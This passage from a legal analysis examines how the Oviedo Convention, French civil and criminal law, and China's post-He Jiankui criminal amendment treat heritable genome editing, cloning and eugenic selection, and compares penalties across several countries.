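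The case is harder to decide if the child is a boy, because men almost never pass on their mitochondria. A clinic might therefore offer to transfer only male embryos to keep the change out of later generations, but the boy is himself a descendant of the woman whose egg the doctors altered. Selecting male embryos could also breach Article 14, which forbids choosing a child's sex except to avoid a serious hereditary disease related to sex.

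States have not treated mitochondrial replacement as a settled matter. Greece has been bound by the treaty since 1999, but in 2019 a clinic in Athens announced a birth after using maternal spindle transfer to treat infertility. The Assembly's 2023 recommendation deals only with nuclear DNA. Schennach opposes mitochondrial replacement but considers it far less dangerous than editing the nucleus. His comparison may justify a separate, milder rule, but it does not change the wording of Article 13.

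### Correcting a disease gene in an embryo

The couple in the opening section, who both had the same recessive disease, had a preventive purpose. But they also wanted their daughter's descendants to inherit the correction, so their aim fails the descendants test however that test is interpreted.

Now suppose they tell the doctor that they care only about their daughter's health. Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019), in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*, argue that lawyers often misinterpret the treaty. The best support for their conclusion is the word "aim":

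1. Article 13 prohibits an aim to modify descendants, and says nothing of interventions that merely have that effect.
2. The drafters accepted that a treatment may change the germline as a side effect.
3. A doctor who corrects an embryo may aim only to spare the future child a disease.
4. The change in her children's DNA would then be a foreseen side effect, and the treatment would be lawful.

This is a serious reading of a carelessly written sentence, but it has three weaknesses. First, the drafters meant "unwanted" effects that only some patients suffer, such as damage from chemotherapy, whereas a successful correction of a very early embryo reaches the germline almost by design. Second, the daughter is herself her parents' descendant, so a doctor who changes her genome at their request arguably has the forbidden aim even if no one is thinking about grandchildren. Third, the descendants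 test would add very little, since the purpose test already excludes enhancement. It might still prohibit editing a healthy carrier embryo solely to protect the next generation, but it is hard to believe that governments wrote the rule for so rare a case.

Bernardo Álvarez (2026), in *Human germline genome editing*, offers a different permissive reading, arguing that some edits only manipulate natural chance and do not modify the genome of descendants as such. If one parent has a single copy of the gene for Huntington's disease, for example, each child has an even chance of not inheriting it. A doctor who corrects an affected embryo uses an existing gene variant to produce a result that could have occurred naturally.

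However, the treaty prohibits "any modification", and an existing embryo has a particular genome whatever its parents might have conceived instead. The cloning protocol's drafters also thought chance worth protecting, so it is awkward to defend an edit by saying that it only interferes with chance. Álvarez's argument is also weakest for the people with the greatest need. Where a couple could conceive a healthy embryo naturally, embryo testing can often find one. But this couple's embryos will all have the disease, so apart from a very rare new mutation, chance could never have given them a healthy child. Álvarez also proposes reforming the rules to make them more certain, which would be safer than relying on a judge to accept her reading.

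The Dutch legal scholar Britta van Beers defends the ban in *Rewriting the Human Genome, Rewriting Human Rights Law?* (2020). She argues that human dignity in this area of law has a collective meaning as well as an individual one. On this view, parents' choices and proof of safety cannot settle whether to allow heritable editing, because the decision affects how people in general understand and treat one another. According to *Heritable human genome editing*, the traditional view is similarly that international human rights law protects the integrity of the genome.

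A collective reading explains features of the treaty that an individual reading does not, such as the drafters' references to the species and the fact that neither consent nor a good result lifts the ban. It helps less in deciding which changes offend dignity, because it is hard to see how the birth of the couple's daughter lowers anyone's standing. Van Beers can reply that the law must consider the practice her birth would begin, and that the boundary between treatment and enhancement may not hold. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it rests on a prediction about society, which people can debate and revise. The treaty provides for this, since Article 28 requires public discussion of such questions and Article 32 allows states to amend the text.

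Until they do, a court should probably hold that Article 13 prohibits the daughter's treatment, whatever her parents say about their aims. Convicting the doctor under a criminal statute that merely copied the article would be much riskier. He could argue that the words "aim" and "descendants" did not give him clear warning, and the legality principle would strongly support that argument. The Assembly's formula would work better in a criminal statute because it prohibits starting a pregnancy with an intentionally edited embryo, whatever anyone's aims for later generations. A legislator who adopted it would still have to decide separately about mitochondrial replacement.

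## Making it a national crime, as France did

The Oviedo Convention leaves each state to choose its own sanctions. France set its first sanctions in 1994, three years before the treaty opened for signature, and made them much heavier in 2004. Its Civil Code lists what nobody may do to the human species, and its Penal Code punishes some of those acts. The largest gap between the two codes concerns gene-edited children.

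### The four rules of Article 16-4

Article 16-4 of the Civil Code, which French Business Law gives in French and English, contains four rules:

1. Nobody may harm the integrity of the human species.
2. Nobody may carry out a eugenic practice that tends "to organise the selection of persons".
3. Nobody may take steps meant to produce a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, living or dead. Parliament added this rule in 2004.
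4. Nobody may change genetic characteristics in order to modify a person's descendants, though research into disease may continue.

The rule on integrity is the broadest, and the code does not define integrity. Senator Guy Cabanel reported for the Senate's law committee on the bill that became Article 16-4. His *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif au respect du corps humain* (1994) notes that both houses had adopted this rule in the same words but does not explain what integrity means.

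The two houses disagreed more about eugenics. The National Assembly first described it as the selection of genes, sex, or physical or racial characteristics. Senators preferred a general definition without a list. The Assembly then wrote the present version. Cabanel's committee wanted to define eugenics as repeated acts of selection in an organised setting, so it accepted that version.

Senators had wanted the rule on descendants to ban "altering" them, but deputies chose "modifying". In French, *altérer* can suggest damage, so a doctor might have argued that correcting a disease gene alters nothing. The word "modifying" rules out that argument. Cabanel acknowledged that it would ban all germline gene therapy, including therapy that might one day stop parents from passing on severely disabling conditions, but his committee accepted it. Legislators therefore foresaw that Article 16-4 would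 stop a couple from correcting a disease gene in their embryo.

The Senate's committee did insist on protecting research. Communist senators had proposed an exception for work on genetic diseases, but deputies removed it because they thought it did not belong in a civil code. The committee restored it to reassure scientists and families. The exception originally covered preventing and treating genetic diseases, but the current text also covers diagnosis and is no longer limited to genetic diseases.

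### From a health offence to a crime against the species

Breaching the Civil Code does not carry a prison sentence. Cabanel's committee noticed that the bill set criminal penalties for selling organs and embryos, but none for some prohibitions it considered extremely serious. It proposed a crime of organised eugenics with a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. According to the Sénat, a joint committee of the two houses accepted the proposal after a small change of wording. The crime became Article 511-1 of the Penal Code, in a part on public health.

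Deputies had passed a first version of the new bioethics bill in January 2002, eleven months before the Raelians claimed to have cloned a child, so the sect did not cause the revision. But the government proposed a "crime against the species" only in January 2003, a few weeks after the announcement, and the unproven claim probably helps to explain why cloning was placed beside crimes against humanity. Noisette reported that the health minister, Jean-François Mattei, also wanted to keep the ban on cloning embryos for medical purposes, and that he called such cloning an open door to reproductive cloning.

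The 2004 law moved eugenics from Article 511-1, among the public health offences, to the new Articles 214-1 to 214-4, which also cover cloning, and raised the maximum sentence to thirty years. It reused the number 511-1 for the offence of giving cells for cloning, so commentaries on "Article 511-1" written before 2004 are about eugenics.

Later that month, the deputy Georges Fenech, in *Question écrite n° 46147*, asked the justice minister how he would apply the new crimes to sects whose doctrine rests on such practices. The minister replied in October 2004 that the new provisions were not retroactive. He said prosecutors would have to show that a sect had linked companies or laboratories and that it was continuing its activities, or at least trying to, for example by seeking egg or sperm donors. Neither man named the Raelians, but on this reasoning nobody could have prosecuted them under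 the new law for what they said they had done in 2002.

### The crimes and their penalties

AP-HP's summary of the 2004 law gives the main penalties. French Business Law's *Article L2163-2* and *Article L2163-5 of the French Public Health Code* set out the lesser offences of giving cells and of cloning for therapy.

| Article | Act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 214-1 | Carrying out a eugenic practice that tends to organise the selection of persons | 30 years and €7.5 million |
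| 214-2 | Intervening in order to bring about the birth of a cloned child | 30 years and €7.5 million |
| 214-3 | Committing either crime as an organised gang | Life and €7.5 million |
| 214-4 | Joining a group or agreement to prepare either crime, if there has been at least one material act of preparation | Life and €7.5 million |
| 511-1 | Giving cells, eggs or sperm for reproductive cloning | 10 years and €150,000 |
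| 511-18-1 | Cloning human embryos for therapeutic purposes | 7 years and €100,000 |

Thirty years is also the basic maximum for poisoning in Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022), while killing someone through ordinary carelessness carries up to three. A doctor who cloned a healthy child would face the same maximum sentence as one who poisoned a patient. Harm to the child cannot explain such a heavy penalty. Legislators must have either thought that cloning injured something larger than the child or wanted to deter anyone tempted to be first.

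A doctor commits the cloning crime as soon as he intervenes with the aim of producing a cloned child, even if the woman miscarries. A scientist who clones an embryo to obtain stem cells does not have that aim, so he commits the lesser offence in Article 511-18-1.

The definition requires the child to be "genetically identical" to someone else but, unlike the Council of Europe's cloning protocol, does not specify that this refers to nuclear genes. A defendant could therefore argue that a clone is not identical because some of its DNA comes from the egg donor. A French court would probably reject this defence, since it would make most cloning legal.

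Under the rules on groups, several people who agree to clone a child and buy the equipment face life in prison, which is oddly harsher than the thirty years faced by a doctor who works alone and succeeds. Cloning requires eggs, a laboratory and several kinds of expertise, so almost everyone who seriously attempted it would work with others and risk the higher penalty. Courts may also dissolve a company that takes part, confiscate its assets or ban it from an activity. French law normally allows a company's fine to reach five times an individual's, which here would be €37.5 million.

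The Journal officiel's *Loi no 2017-242 du 27 février 2017 portant réforme de la prescription* (2017) sets the thirty-year limit on prosecution, compared with twenty years for most other serious crimes, and restarts the period with each formal step in an investigation. For cloning, the period starts when the cloned child turns 18, so prosecutors could still open a case when she is 47. For eugenics, it starts from the act. That is a strange choice if the law is meant to protect later generations, who may discover the consequences only after the thirty years have passed.

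French law also applies to some acts abroad. According to the minister's reply to Fenech, France can prosecute a French citizen for cloning or eugenics in another country even if that country allows it and has made no complaint. France can also prosecute foreigners who normally live in France if they let someone abroad take their cells for cloning, which the minister called "client cloning". The English translation of Article 511-1 refers to the "taking" of cells, but the French text punishes the person who lets someone else take them.

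That offence would not cover every client. The couple in the earlier example asked a clinic to clone their dead daughter. If the mother provided the egg, she gave a gamete for cloning and could go to prison for ten years. If the clinic used a donor's egg and a stored sample of the girl's cells, neither parent gave anything from their own body, so a prosecutor would have to charge them as accomplices to the doctor's crime.

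Article 511-1-2 makes it an offence to spread propaganda or advertising for eugenics or reproductive cloning. The minister thought it would apply to a website accessible in France. If a French citizen published the material abroad, prosecutors would need to show that it was also an offence there, and to have a complaint from a victim or the foreign government. The article is easy to apply to a clinic that advertises cloning, but it is much less clear whether a philosopher who argues that parents should select the healthiest embryo is spreading propaganda for eugenics. A legislator who wanted to protect academic debate would do better to ban only the advertising of services.

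Nobody seems to have been prosecuted under Articles 214-1 to 214-4. The laws may have deterred people, but the technical difficulty of cloning would explain this just as well. The lack of cases also means no court has interpreted the phrase on which the crime of eugenics depends.

### What counts as organising selection

Without court decisions, a judge would have to rely on what legislators and officials have written about eugenics. They have defined it in different ways:

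- Cabanel's committee had in mind repeated acts of selection in an organised setting.
- AP-HP's *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995 commentaire des dispositions pénales* (1995) requires an attempt to improve the genetic characteristics of the human species. It excludes gene therapy for hereditary disease, because the target was a "global enterprise" of improvement by selection.
- The deputy Emmanuelle Ménard (2022), in *Amendement no 207*, used a definition based on selecting the genes of a population's future generations according to a framework fixed in advance.

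Suppose a clinic in Paris tests the embryos of five hundred couples, uses polygenic scores to rank them by predicted risk of heart disease and predicted success at school, and lets each couple choose. A polygenic score adds up the small statistical effects of many gene variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease or likely level of a trait such as height.

The clinic has committed the crime under the Senate committee's definition, because it selects repeatedly and in an organised way. It probably has not under the circular's definition, because it sells a service to couples and has no plan to improve the species. The answer is unclear under the definition Ménard used, because the scoring formula is a framework fixed in advance, but five hundred unconnected couples are not obviously a population.

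The word "persons" causes another difficulty. French law does not treat an embryo in a laboratory as a person, so the clinic could argue that it selected only embryos. The prosecutor could sensibly answer that choosing embryos determines which persons will be born. Without that reading, the crime would have little to do with reproductive medicine. But criminal courts must interpret offences strictly, and an acquittal seems more likely than a thirty-year sentence.

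The clinic would still be liable under the rules on embryo testing, which limit what a laboratory may look for. According to AP-HP's circular, anyone who broke them under the 1994 law risked two years in prison. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case on this charge, because a court can easily determine what the clinic tested for.

Lawful embryo testing is a problem for a broad reading of Article 214-1. A public hospital that tests embryos for cystic fibrosis also selects repeatedly, in an organised setting and by a criterion fixed in advance. Its doctors are protected from prosecution because another law authorises the test, but nothing in the wording of the crime distinguishes them from the polygenic clinic. The requirement that a practice be "eugenic" should distinguish them, but the code does not define that word either.

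A clearer case would be a government programme that required every couple to have their embryos tested and ordered laboratories to discard those with any of fifty listed conditions. It would meet all the definitions because it is organised and repeated, and uses a fixed list with the aim of improving the population's genes. The officials and doctors who ran it could face life imprisonment if a court found that they had acted as an organised gang.

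In practice, a government with that plan would first ask parliament to authorise it, and the new law would protect the officials as the present one protects hospital doctors. The constitution is then the better safeguard. In *Décision n° 2021-821 DC du 29 juillet 2021* (2021), the Conseil constitutionnel held that the ban on organised eugenics helps to secure human dignity, a constitutional principle. It added that parliament may replace existing laws, but not in a way that deprives such principles of legal protection. Ménard tried to write the ban into the constitution through an amendment to a bill on abortion and contraception, but the amendment lapsed.

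The programme is harder to judge if the state only pays for the tests and encourages couples to use them. Each couple decides freely, but the government may hope that fewer children will be born with the listed conditions. Whether this is a crime ought to depend on how free the choice is, but Article 214-1 does not mention consent or pressure. A clearer law would punish anyone who forces or pressures people to select embryos, or who makes selection a condition of medical care or other benefits. It would cover the compulsory programme and protect the equality of citizens. Parliament could then deal with the polygenic clinic through the rules on testing, with a penalty suited to a commercial offence.

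### Why an edited birth is not a crime in itself

Suppose a doctor in Lyon corrects the disease gene for the couple in the opening section, and their daughter is born healthy. He has broken the fourth rule of Article 16-4, but he has not committed any of the four species crimes. The girl is not a clone. The doctor changed one embryo instead of choosing among several, and he organised nothing by giving a single treatment. According to the 1995 circular, legislators also did not intend the eugenics offence to prohibit gene therapy.

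Parliament has had several chances to make such a birth a crime. In 1994, Cabanel's committee considered punishing anyone who harmed a person's descendants by deliberately altering inheritable characteristics. It decided to rely on the ordinary offences of assault and mutilation, provided that the justice ministry confirmed they would apply. Those offences apply badly, because there is no person to assault when the doctor edits the embryo, and the daughter has no injury if the edit works.

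The 2004 law (text available from ENS de Lyon) bars patents on processes for cloning human beings and for modifying their genetic identity, but of the two it made only cloning a crime. This would be stronger evidence of a deliberate choice if parliament had written the patent rules itself, but it adapted them from a European directive.

In May 2021, *Amendement no 339* (Breton, Corneloup and colleagues, 2021) would have added "the modification of genetic characteristics" to the rule on eugenics in Article 16-4 of the Civil Code. It would not have changed the Penal Code. The Assembly rejected the amendment. Deputies may have thought it unnecessary, since the article already prohibits changes aimed at descendants. After the vote, both codes still defined organised eugenics by selection alone.

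The doctor could still face lesser charges. The 1994 laws set penalties of seven years in prison for experimenting on embryos outside the legal conditions and five years for using assisted reproduction for a purpose the law did not allow. French law now forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an embryo used in research. A prosecutor would probably begin with that ban, but the doctor might reply that he was treating a patient's embryo, not doing research. A charge based on the purpose of assisted reproduction has become harder to prove because parliament redefined that purpose in 2021 as fulfilling a couple's or woman's plan to have a child, and a couple who want their embryo corrected have such a plan.

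A civil judge might be able to stop the plan if someone discovered it in time, for instance because a clinic advertised it. Article 16-2 of the Civil Code allows judges to order whatever is needed to prevent unlawful interference with the human body or its elements.

The result is hard to defend if the law is meant to protect the integrity of the species. A clone's nuclear genes already exist in another person, so her birth adds nothing new to what humans inherit. An edit can add something new and pass it to every later generation. Yet someone who produces a healthy clone risks thirty years in prison, while someone whose careless editing leaves a child severely disabled might face seven. A French couple who have an embryo edited abroad commit none of the species crimes, but they could go to prison for giving cells to a foreign cloning clinic.

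Parliament could close the gap by making it an offence to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose nuclear DNA someone has intentionally edited. It would then have to set the penalty. Thirty years would be excessive for a doctor who corrected a serious disease with the parents' consent, for the reasons given in the discussion of equality. A shorter sentence for that doctor, and a heavier one for enhancement or for recklessness about the child's health, would fit the penalty to the conduct.

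### Edited embryos in the laboratory

France has been much more willing to allow editing when no child will be born. From 2011 the public health code prohibited the creation of "transgenic or chimeric" embryos, but did not define either term. The national ethics committee took "transgenic" to mean containing inserted foreign DNA. CRISPR can also delete or change a few letters of DNA without inserting foreign DNA, so scientists could not be sure whether the ban covered such edits. Bioy (2020), in *Recherches sur les cellules souches, précisions relatives aux statuts de l'embryon*, adds that "creation" was unclear, since it might refer to laboratory work or only to implantation.

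The 2021 bioethics law removed the ban on transgenic embryos but kept a ban on creating chimeras by adding cells from other species to a human embryo. A group of deputies asked the Conseil constitutionnel to strike down the removal, arguing that parliament had set no aims or limits for the new technique and so had failed to protect the embryo's integrity, the genetic heritage of the human species and human dignity.

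The judges upheld the law on 29 July 2021 because they found effective safeguards around the research:

- The Agence de la biomédecine, the national regulator, must authorise each project. It checks that the research is scientifically relevant, that it serves medicine or improves knowledge of human biology, and that scientists cannot do it without human embryos.
- Scientists may use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, with the donors' consent.
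- The project must respect the Civil Code's principles, including those in Article 16-4.
- Nobody may transfer the embryos to a uterus, and scientists must stop growing them by the fourteenth day.

The deputies had appealed to the genetic heritage of the species, but the Conseil constitutionnel based its answer on human dignity and did not treat that heritage as separately protected by the constitution. A future litigant who objects to gene editing would therefore do better to argue that it degrades people than that it changes the genome.

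Bioy wrote while the bill was still before parliament, and thought it showed a change in what French law protects. Legislators had once justified limits on research by the value of the embryo. By 2020 they allowed scientists to use and destroy embryos purely to gain knowledge, and objected only when research seemed to threaten the boundary of the species. He concluded that the species had become the "new frontier", and that only the birth of a modified child still shocked people. He disliked this change because he had doubts about "species" as a legal concept.

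The 2021 law supports much of his reading. A scientist may now edit a human embryo, study it for two weeks and destroy it, but may not let it become a child. If the embryo's own integrity were the main concern, destroying it would be worse than correcting it. The bill that Bioy studied also allowed clinical research on embryos intended for birth, to make fertility treatment more effective, but not research meant to modify their genomes.

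The ban on transfer is weaker evidence. It covers every embryo used in this kind of research, edited or not, so it cannot be only about the species. Bioy himself mentions two other reasons for it, both concerning a particular person: the risk to the future child, and the feeling that no human being should have begun life as laboratory material. The Penal Code also does not punish the birth of an edited child, which is strange if the species really is the new frontier.

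The rules for laboratories have at least been enforced in some cases. Between 2004 and 2019, the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, which opposes embryo research, challenged 45 of the regulator's 184 decisions, according to a newspaper report that Bioy cites. Only three succeeded. In one failed project, the scientists had not shown that they needed human embryos, because they had not first tested their idea on animals. These cases involved ordinary requirements of evidence and record-keeping, which judges can check, and nobody has had comparable success by invoking "the integrity of the human species".

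### The review of 2026

Under the 2021 law, the national ethics committee (CCNE) must hold a public consultation before any reform of bioethics law, and at least every five years. The latest took place in the first half of 2026, and CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026) records the results. The committee's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, presents the document as a faithful account of the debates, not the committee's official position. He concludes from the debates that being able to do something does not mean that one should, and that bioethics must consider the future generations who will live with today's choices.

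The introduction raises the possibility that organoids (small organ-like structures grown from stem cells), genetic engineering and AI might soon let people create the human being they dream of, freed from human limits. It treats this as a hypothetical question, to be answered by weighing principles as well as the benefits and risks for the person. That approach is closer to the Conseil constitutionnel's emphasis on dignity than to the Civil Code's protection of the species.

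The consultation had ten themes, including genetic testing, procreation and stem cells, but none on heritable editing or the species crimes. OPECST's evaluation of the 2021 law is the other main preparation for the next revision, planned for 2028. The CCNE also asked the citizens' committee for an opinion on genetic tests, a subject that may affect the crime of eugenics more than any direct proposal to amend it. If parliament allows hospitals to test embryos for more conditions, they will legally carry out more organised selection. Legislators would then need to define much more precisely which kinds of selection are still punishable by thirty years in prison.

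## Enforcing a ban on gene-edited births after He Jiankui

In 2018 China's rules barred anyone from producing a child from an edited embryo, but its criminal law contained no such offence. France is in much the same position today. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the rules, and the authorities found out only after twins were born. Several governments have since changed their laws, and private companies have raised money to develop embryo editing. Whether a ban would stop a second case depends on how early someone would notice it and whom the law could punish.

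### How He got past the rules

He Jiankui recruited eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018, and one couple dropped out, according to South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case*. In the other seven, the man had HIV and the woman did not. The team used CRISPR to disable the gene CCR5 in the couples' embryos, because most strains of HIV need the gene's protein to enter a cell. Two women became pregnant. One had twin girls, whom He called Lulu and Nana, and the other had one child after the experiment became public.

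The medical case for the experiment was weak. Scientists objected that doctors could already control HIV with safer, better-tested drugs, as Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022) recount in *Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"*. Experts who commented on He's unpublished manuscript doubted that the twins would have lifelong immunity to HIV.

The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* describes the Chinese rules at the time. Ethics guidelines from 2003 let scientists edit human embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but not implant them, and set no penalties. A 2001 health ministry regulation required clinics to follow technical standards that banned genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction. A clinic that broke the regulation risked a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300. He Jiankui paid each couple 280,000 yuan, more than nine times the maximum fine, to keep the trial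 confidential.

These rules relied on ethics committees to stop a dangerous project before it began. Prosecutors showed at the trial that He Jiankui's team had forged an ethics certificate (Xinhua, *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial*, 2019). The team also gave false information to the doctors who transferred the embryos, so the doctors did not know what they were implanting.

### A conviction for practising without a licence

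On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, of illegal medical practice under Article 336 of the Criminal Law. All three had pleaded guilty. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin received an 18-month suspended sentence and a fine of 500,000 yuan.

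At the time, Article 336 punished people who practised medicine without a licence if the circumstances were serious. None of the three defendants had a licence, and the court could treat a clinical trial as medical activity. He Jiankui received three years, the maximum sentence unless the prosecution proved serious harm to a patient's health.

The bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu objected in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that the court had reduced the first births of gene-edited children to a licensing offence, which they called "ridiculous". They noted that the court had also blamed the defendants for using an unproven technique on patients and breaching research ethics, but neither was a crime in China. They added that the secrecy and the payments invalidated the couples' consent.

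Their objection is a strong criticism of the law as it stood, but a weaker one of the court. A licensed fertility doctor could have done everything He did without committing this crime, so the charge was a poor fit for what He had done wrong. But the judges could not convict him of an offence that did not exist. A Chinese lawyer had suggested charging him with endangering public safety, which carries much heavier sentences, but prosecutors would have struggled to show that two pregnancies put the public in danger.

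Lei and Qiu were mainly concerned that the technique was used before ethical conditions had been met. Zhou Qi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Xinhua that the impact would be irreversible if edited genes entered the human gene pool, which is closer to an argument about the species. The court instead found that the defendants had acted for fame and gain and had seriously "disrupted medical order".

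The National Health Commission also banned the three for life from work in assisted reproduction, and the science ministry barred them from public research funds. These bans do more to prevent a repeat than a three-year sentence does, if they are enforced. The University of Kent's *Looking Back into the Future* (2023) records that when He took part in a discussion with other academics in 2023, nobody could establish what restrictions applied to his research or which institution was responsible for them.

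### The crime China added in 2021

China's legislators first responded with a general duty in Article 1009 of the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, which requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and forbids it to endanger health, offend morals or harm the public interest. The Biosecurity Law of October 2020 punishes prohibited research with fines of 1 to 10 million yuan, or ten to twenty times the illegal income, and with professional bans of ten years to life.

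The specific crime followed in Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, which legislators adopted on 26 December 2020 and which took effect on 1 March 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*. It applies to anyone who implants:

- an edited or cloned human embryo in a human being or an animal; or
- an edited or cloned animal embryo in a human being.

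If the circumstances are "serious", the offender faces up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. If they are "especially serious", the sentence is three to seven years and a fine. A medical licence is no defence, which closes the gap Lei and Qiu had criticised.

Wang and colleagues think legislators criminalized a narrow physical act to avoid deciding which uses of gene editing are acceptable. That suits the legality principle, because a doctor can easily tell whether she is transferring an edited embryo. But the amendment does not define "serious", so judges have to decide in each case whether the act was a crime.

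The wording would also have been hard to apply to He himself. The doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited, and He did not perform the transfers. A prosecutor would have had to argue that He implanted the embryos by deceiving the doctors into doing it. A court would probably accept this, but the law could avoid the problem by punishing anyone who implants an edited embryo "or causes another person to do so".

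In July 2024 a national ethics committee under the science ministry issued a guideline on human genome editing. It calls any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not permitted" (translated in Wei 2024, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*). Under the guideline, such research might one day go ahead if scientists settled questions of safety and effectiveness and compared the alternatives, and if there were broad social consensus and strict supervision. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, see this as a shift towards supporting innovation.

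The guideline and the 2021 offence could eventually conflict. The offence does not depend on breaking any other rule, so a doctor with official approval for a trial would still commit the prohibited act by transferring an edited embryo. Her liability would then depend on whether the court considered the circumstances serious. China would need to write an exception into the Criminal Law before approving any such trial.

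### Medical order or the species?

The new crime's place in the Criminal Law suggests that it is meant to protect public health. Legislators put it under Article 336, next to illegal medical practice, in the part on crimes against public health. NPC Observer also lists the amendment in a special legislative plan for public health. This is weaker evidence, since the amendment also changed many unrelated offences.

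The prohibited acts suggest that the law has a wider purpose than maintaining order in the medical profession. Implanting a cloned human embryo in an animal is a crime even if it injures no patient. That rule makes more sense if legislators also wanted to protect human identity, or the boundary between humans and other animals.

Li Zhenkang (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, warns that cloning and mixing species could challenge the foundations of human identity, but does not identify the interest that the offence protects. The harms he discusses at length are social. Employers and insurers might discriminate against people because of their genes, wealthy families might buy advantages that their descendants inherit, and claims of genetic superiority might damage relations between ethnic groups.

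These are all harms to equality, so the Chinese crime is most convincingly read as protecting public health first and social equality second. Unlike Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code, its wording does not make the integrity of the species a separate interest.

The difference could decide a case. Suppose a licensed doctor in Shanghai treats the couple from the opening section, who both have the same recessive disease. She tells them the truth about the risks, corrects the gene and transfers the embryo. Their daughter is healthy. The doctor would have committed no crime before 2021, but she has now committed the prohibited act, and the court must decide whether the circumstances were serious.

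A judge who thinks the law protects medical order would look for deception, forged papers, reckless methods or an injured patient. If he found only a breach of the ethics rules, he might well acquit the defendant. A judge who thinks it protects the species would treat the inherited change itself as the serious circumstance. The daughter's good health would not help the defence, because a healthy daughter is more likely to have children of her own. Legislators could prevent these two defensible readings from producing opposite verdicts by listing the serious circumstances, such as deceiving patients, causing injury, editing for enhancement or repeating the offence.

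### Many bans, very different penalties

The number of national bans gives little idea of how well they work. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites an early survey of 39 countries, in which 25 banned human genome editing by legislation and four (China, India, Ireland and Japan) by guidelines alone. The 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, described in the opening section, covered far more countries and found 75 that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos.

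China was among the 75, although its new crime did not yet exist. Baylis and colleagues recorded policies of every kind, including guidelines without penalties, so their figures show how widely governments disapproved of heritable editing in 2020, but not how many could have imprisoned someone for it.

Since then, two of the four countries that relied on guidelines have turned to criminal law, China in 2021 and Japan in 2026. Professional opinion has moved slightly the other way. Zou and colleagues note that in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The table compares the Chinese crime with the main rules in seven other countries.

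| Country | Prohibited act | Maximum prison term | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Implanting an edited human embryo | 7 years | Chinese citizens, but prosecutors may drop a case if the maximum is three years |
| Canada | Altering a human cell or embryo so that descendants can inherit the change | 10 years | Acts in Canada |
| Australia | Altering a human cell with the intention that descendants inherit the change | 15 years | Acts or results at least partly in Australia |
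| Germany | Altering a germline cell, or using an altered egg or sperm for fertilisation | 5 years | German citizens, if the act is also a crime where they do it; people who help from Germany |
| United Kingdom | Placing in a woman an embryo with altered DNA | 10 years | Acts in the United Kingdom |
| Japan | Implanting a genome-edited embryo | 10 years | Acts in Japan, by default |
| South Africa | Manipulating human genetic material, possibly only for cloning | 5 years | Acts in South Africa |
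| United States | No direct ban; the Food and Drug Administration may not accept applications for trials | None in the budget rider; 1 year for a first breach of federal drug law | None for treatment abroad |

Britain and Australia make exceptions for licensed mitochondrial replacement.

Which act a law punishes affects both research and enforcement. Canada and Germany punish the editing itself, so an inspector who finds edited embryos in a laboratory can act before anyone is pregnant. But scientists there cannot do the basic research that Britain licenses and Japan and China allow. In those three countries the crime begins when the edited embryo is transferred to the uterus, a procedure that takes a few minutes and looks like any other fertility treatment.

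South Africa's position is disputed. Section 57 of its National Health Act says that nobody may manipulate genetic material, including that of embryos, or engage in any activity "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". If the quoted phrase applies to both prohibitions, the section bans only cloning. If it applies only to the second, the section also bans editing, and would even seem to cover ordinary gene therapy. In May 2024 the health department published research ethics guidelines that, according to Zou and colleagues, take a more encouraging tone on heritable editing than other countries do. Guidelines cannot repeal a statute, but they could make a prosecution harder, because a defendant would argue that the government had treated the practice as open to approval. Parliament would do better to rewrite the section.

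In the United States, Congress restricts gene-edited births through a rider, a condition attached to the annual budget. Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test new medicines on people, and the rider stops the agency from accepting any application that involves inherited changes to embryos. Jewish World Review reports that privately funded embryo editing in the laboratory remains legal. The rider deters companies that want to operate legally, but Congress has to renew it each year. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the rules might change because the Trump administration favours deregulation and fertility treatment.

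### The companies and the call for a moratorium

In 2025 several American startups announced plans to edit human embryos. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur and He Jiankui's former partner, co-founded a New York company called Manhattan Project, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics. She told NPR she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". Preventive, in San Francisco, said it had raised almost $30 million. Its backers reportedly include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his husband, Oliver Mulherin (KTVU, *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*). A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was based in California.

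Two of the three, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, shut down around the end of 2025. Manhattan Genomics stopped work after a conflict between its founders over an entity that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Money and internal disputes ended both projects, and no regulator had to intervene.

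Tie launched Origin Genomics in March 2026. The company described itself as "solely focused on research" and promised to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board (Origin Genomics' launch statement). A photograph in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) shows the company testing its technology on cells in New York in September. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) names Preventive as the other active company.

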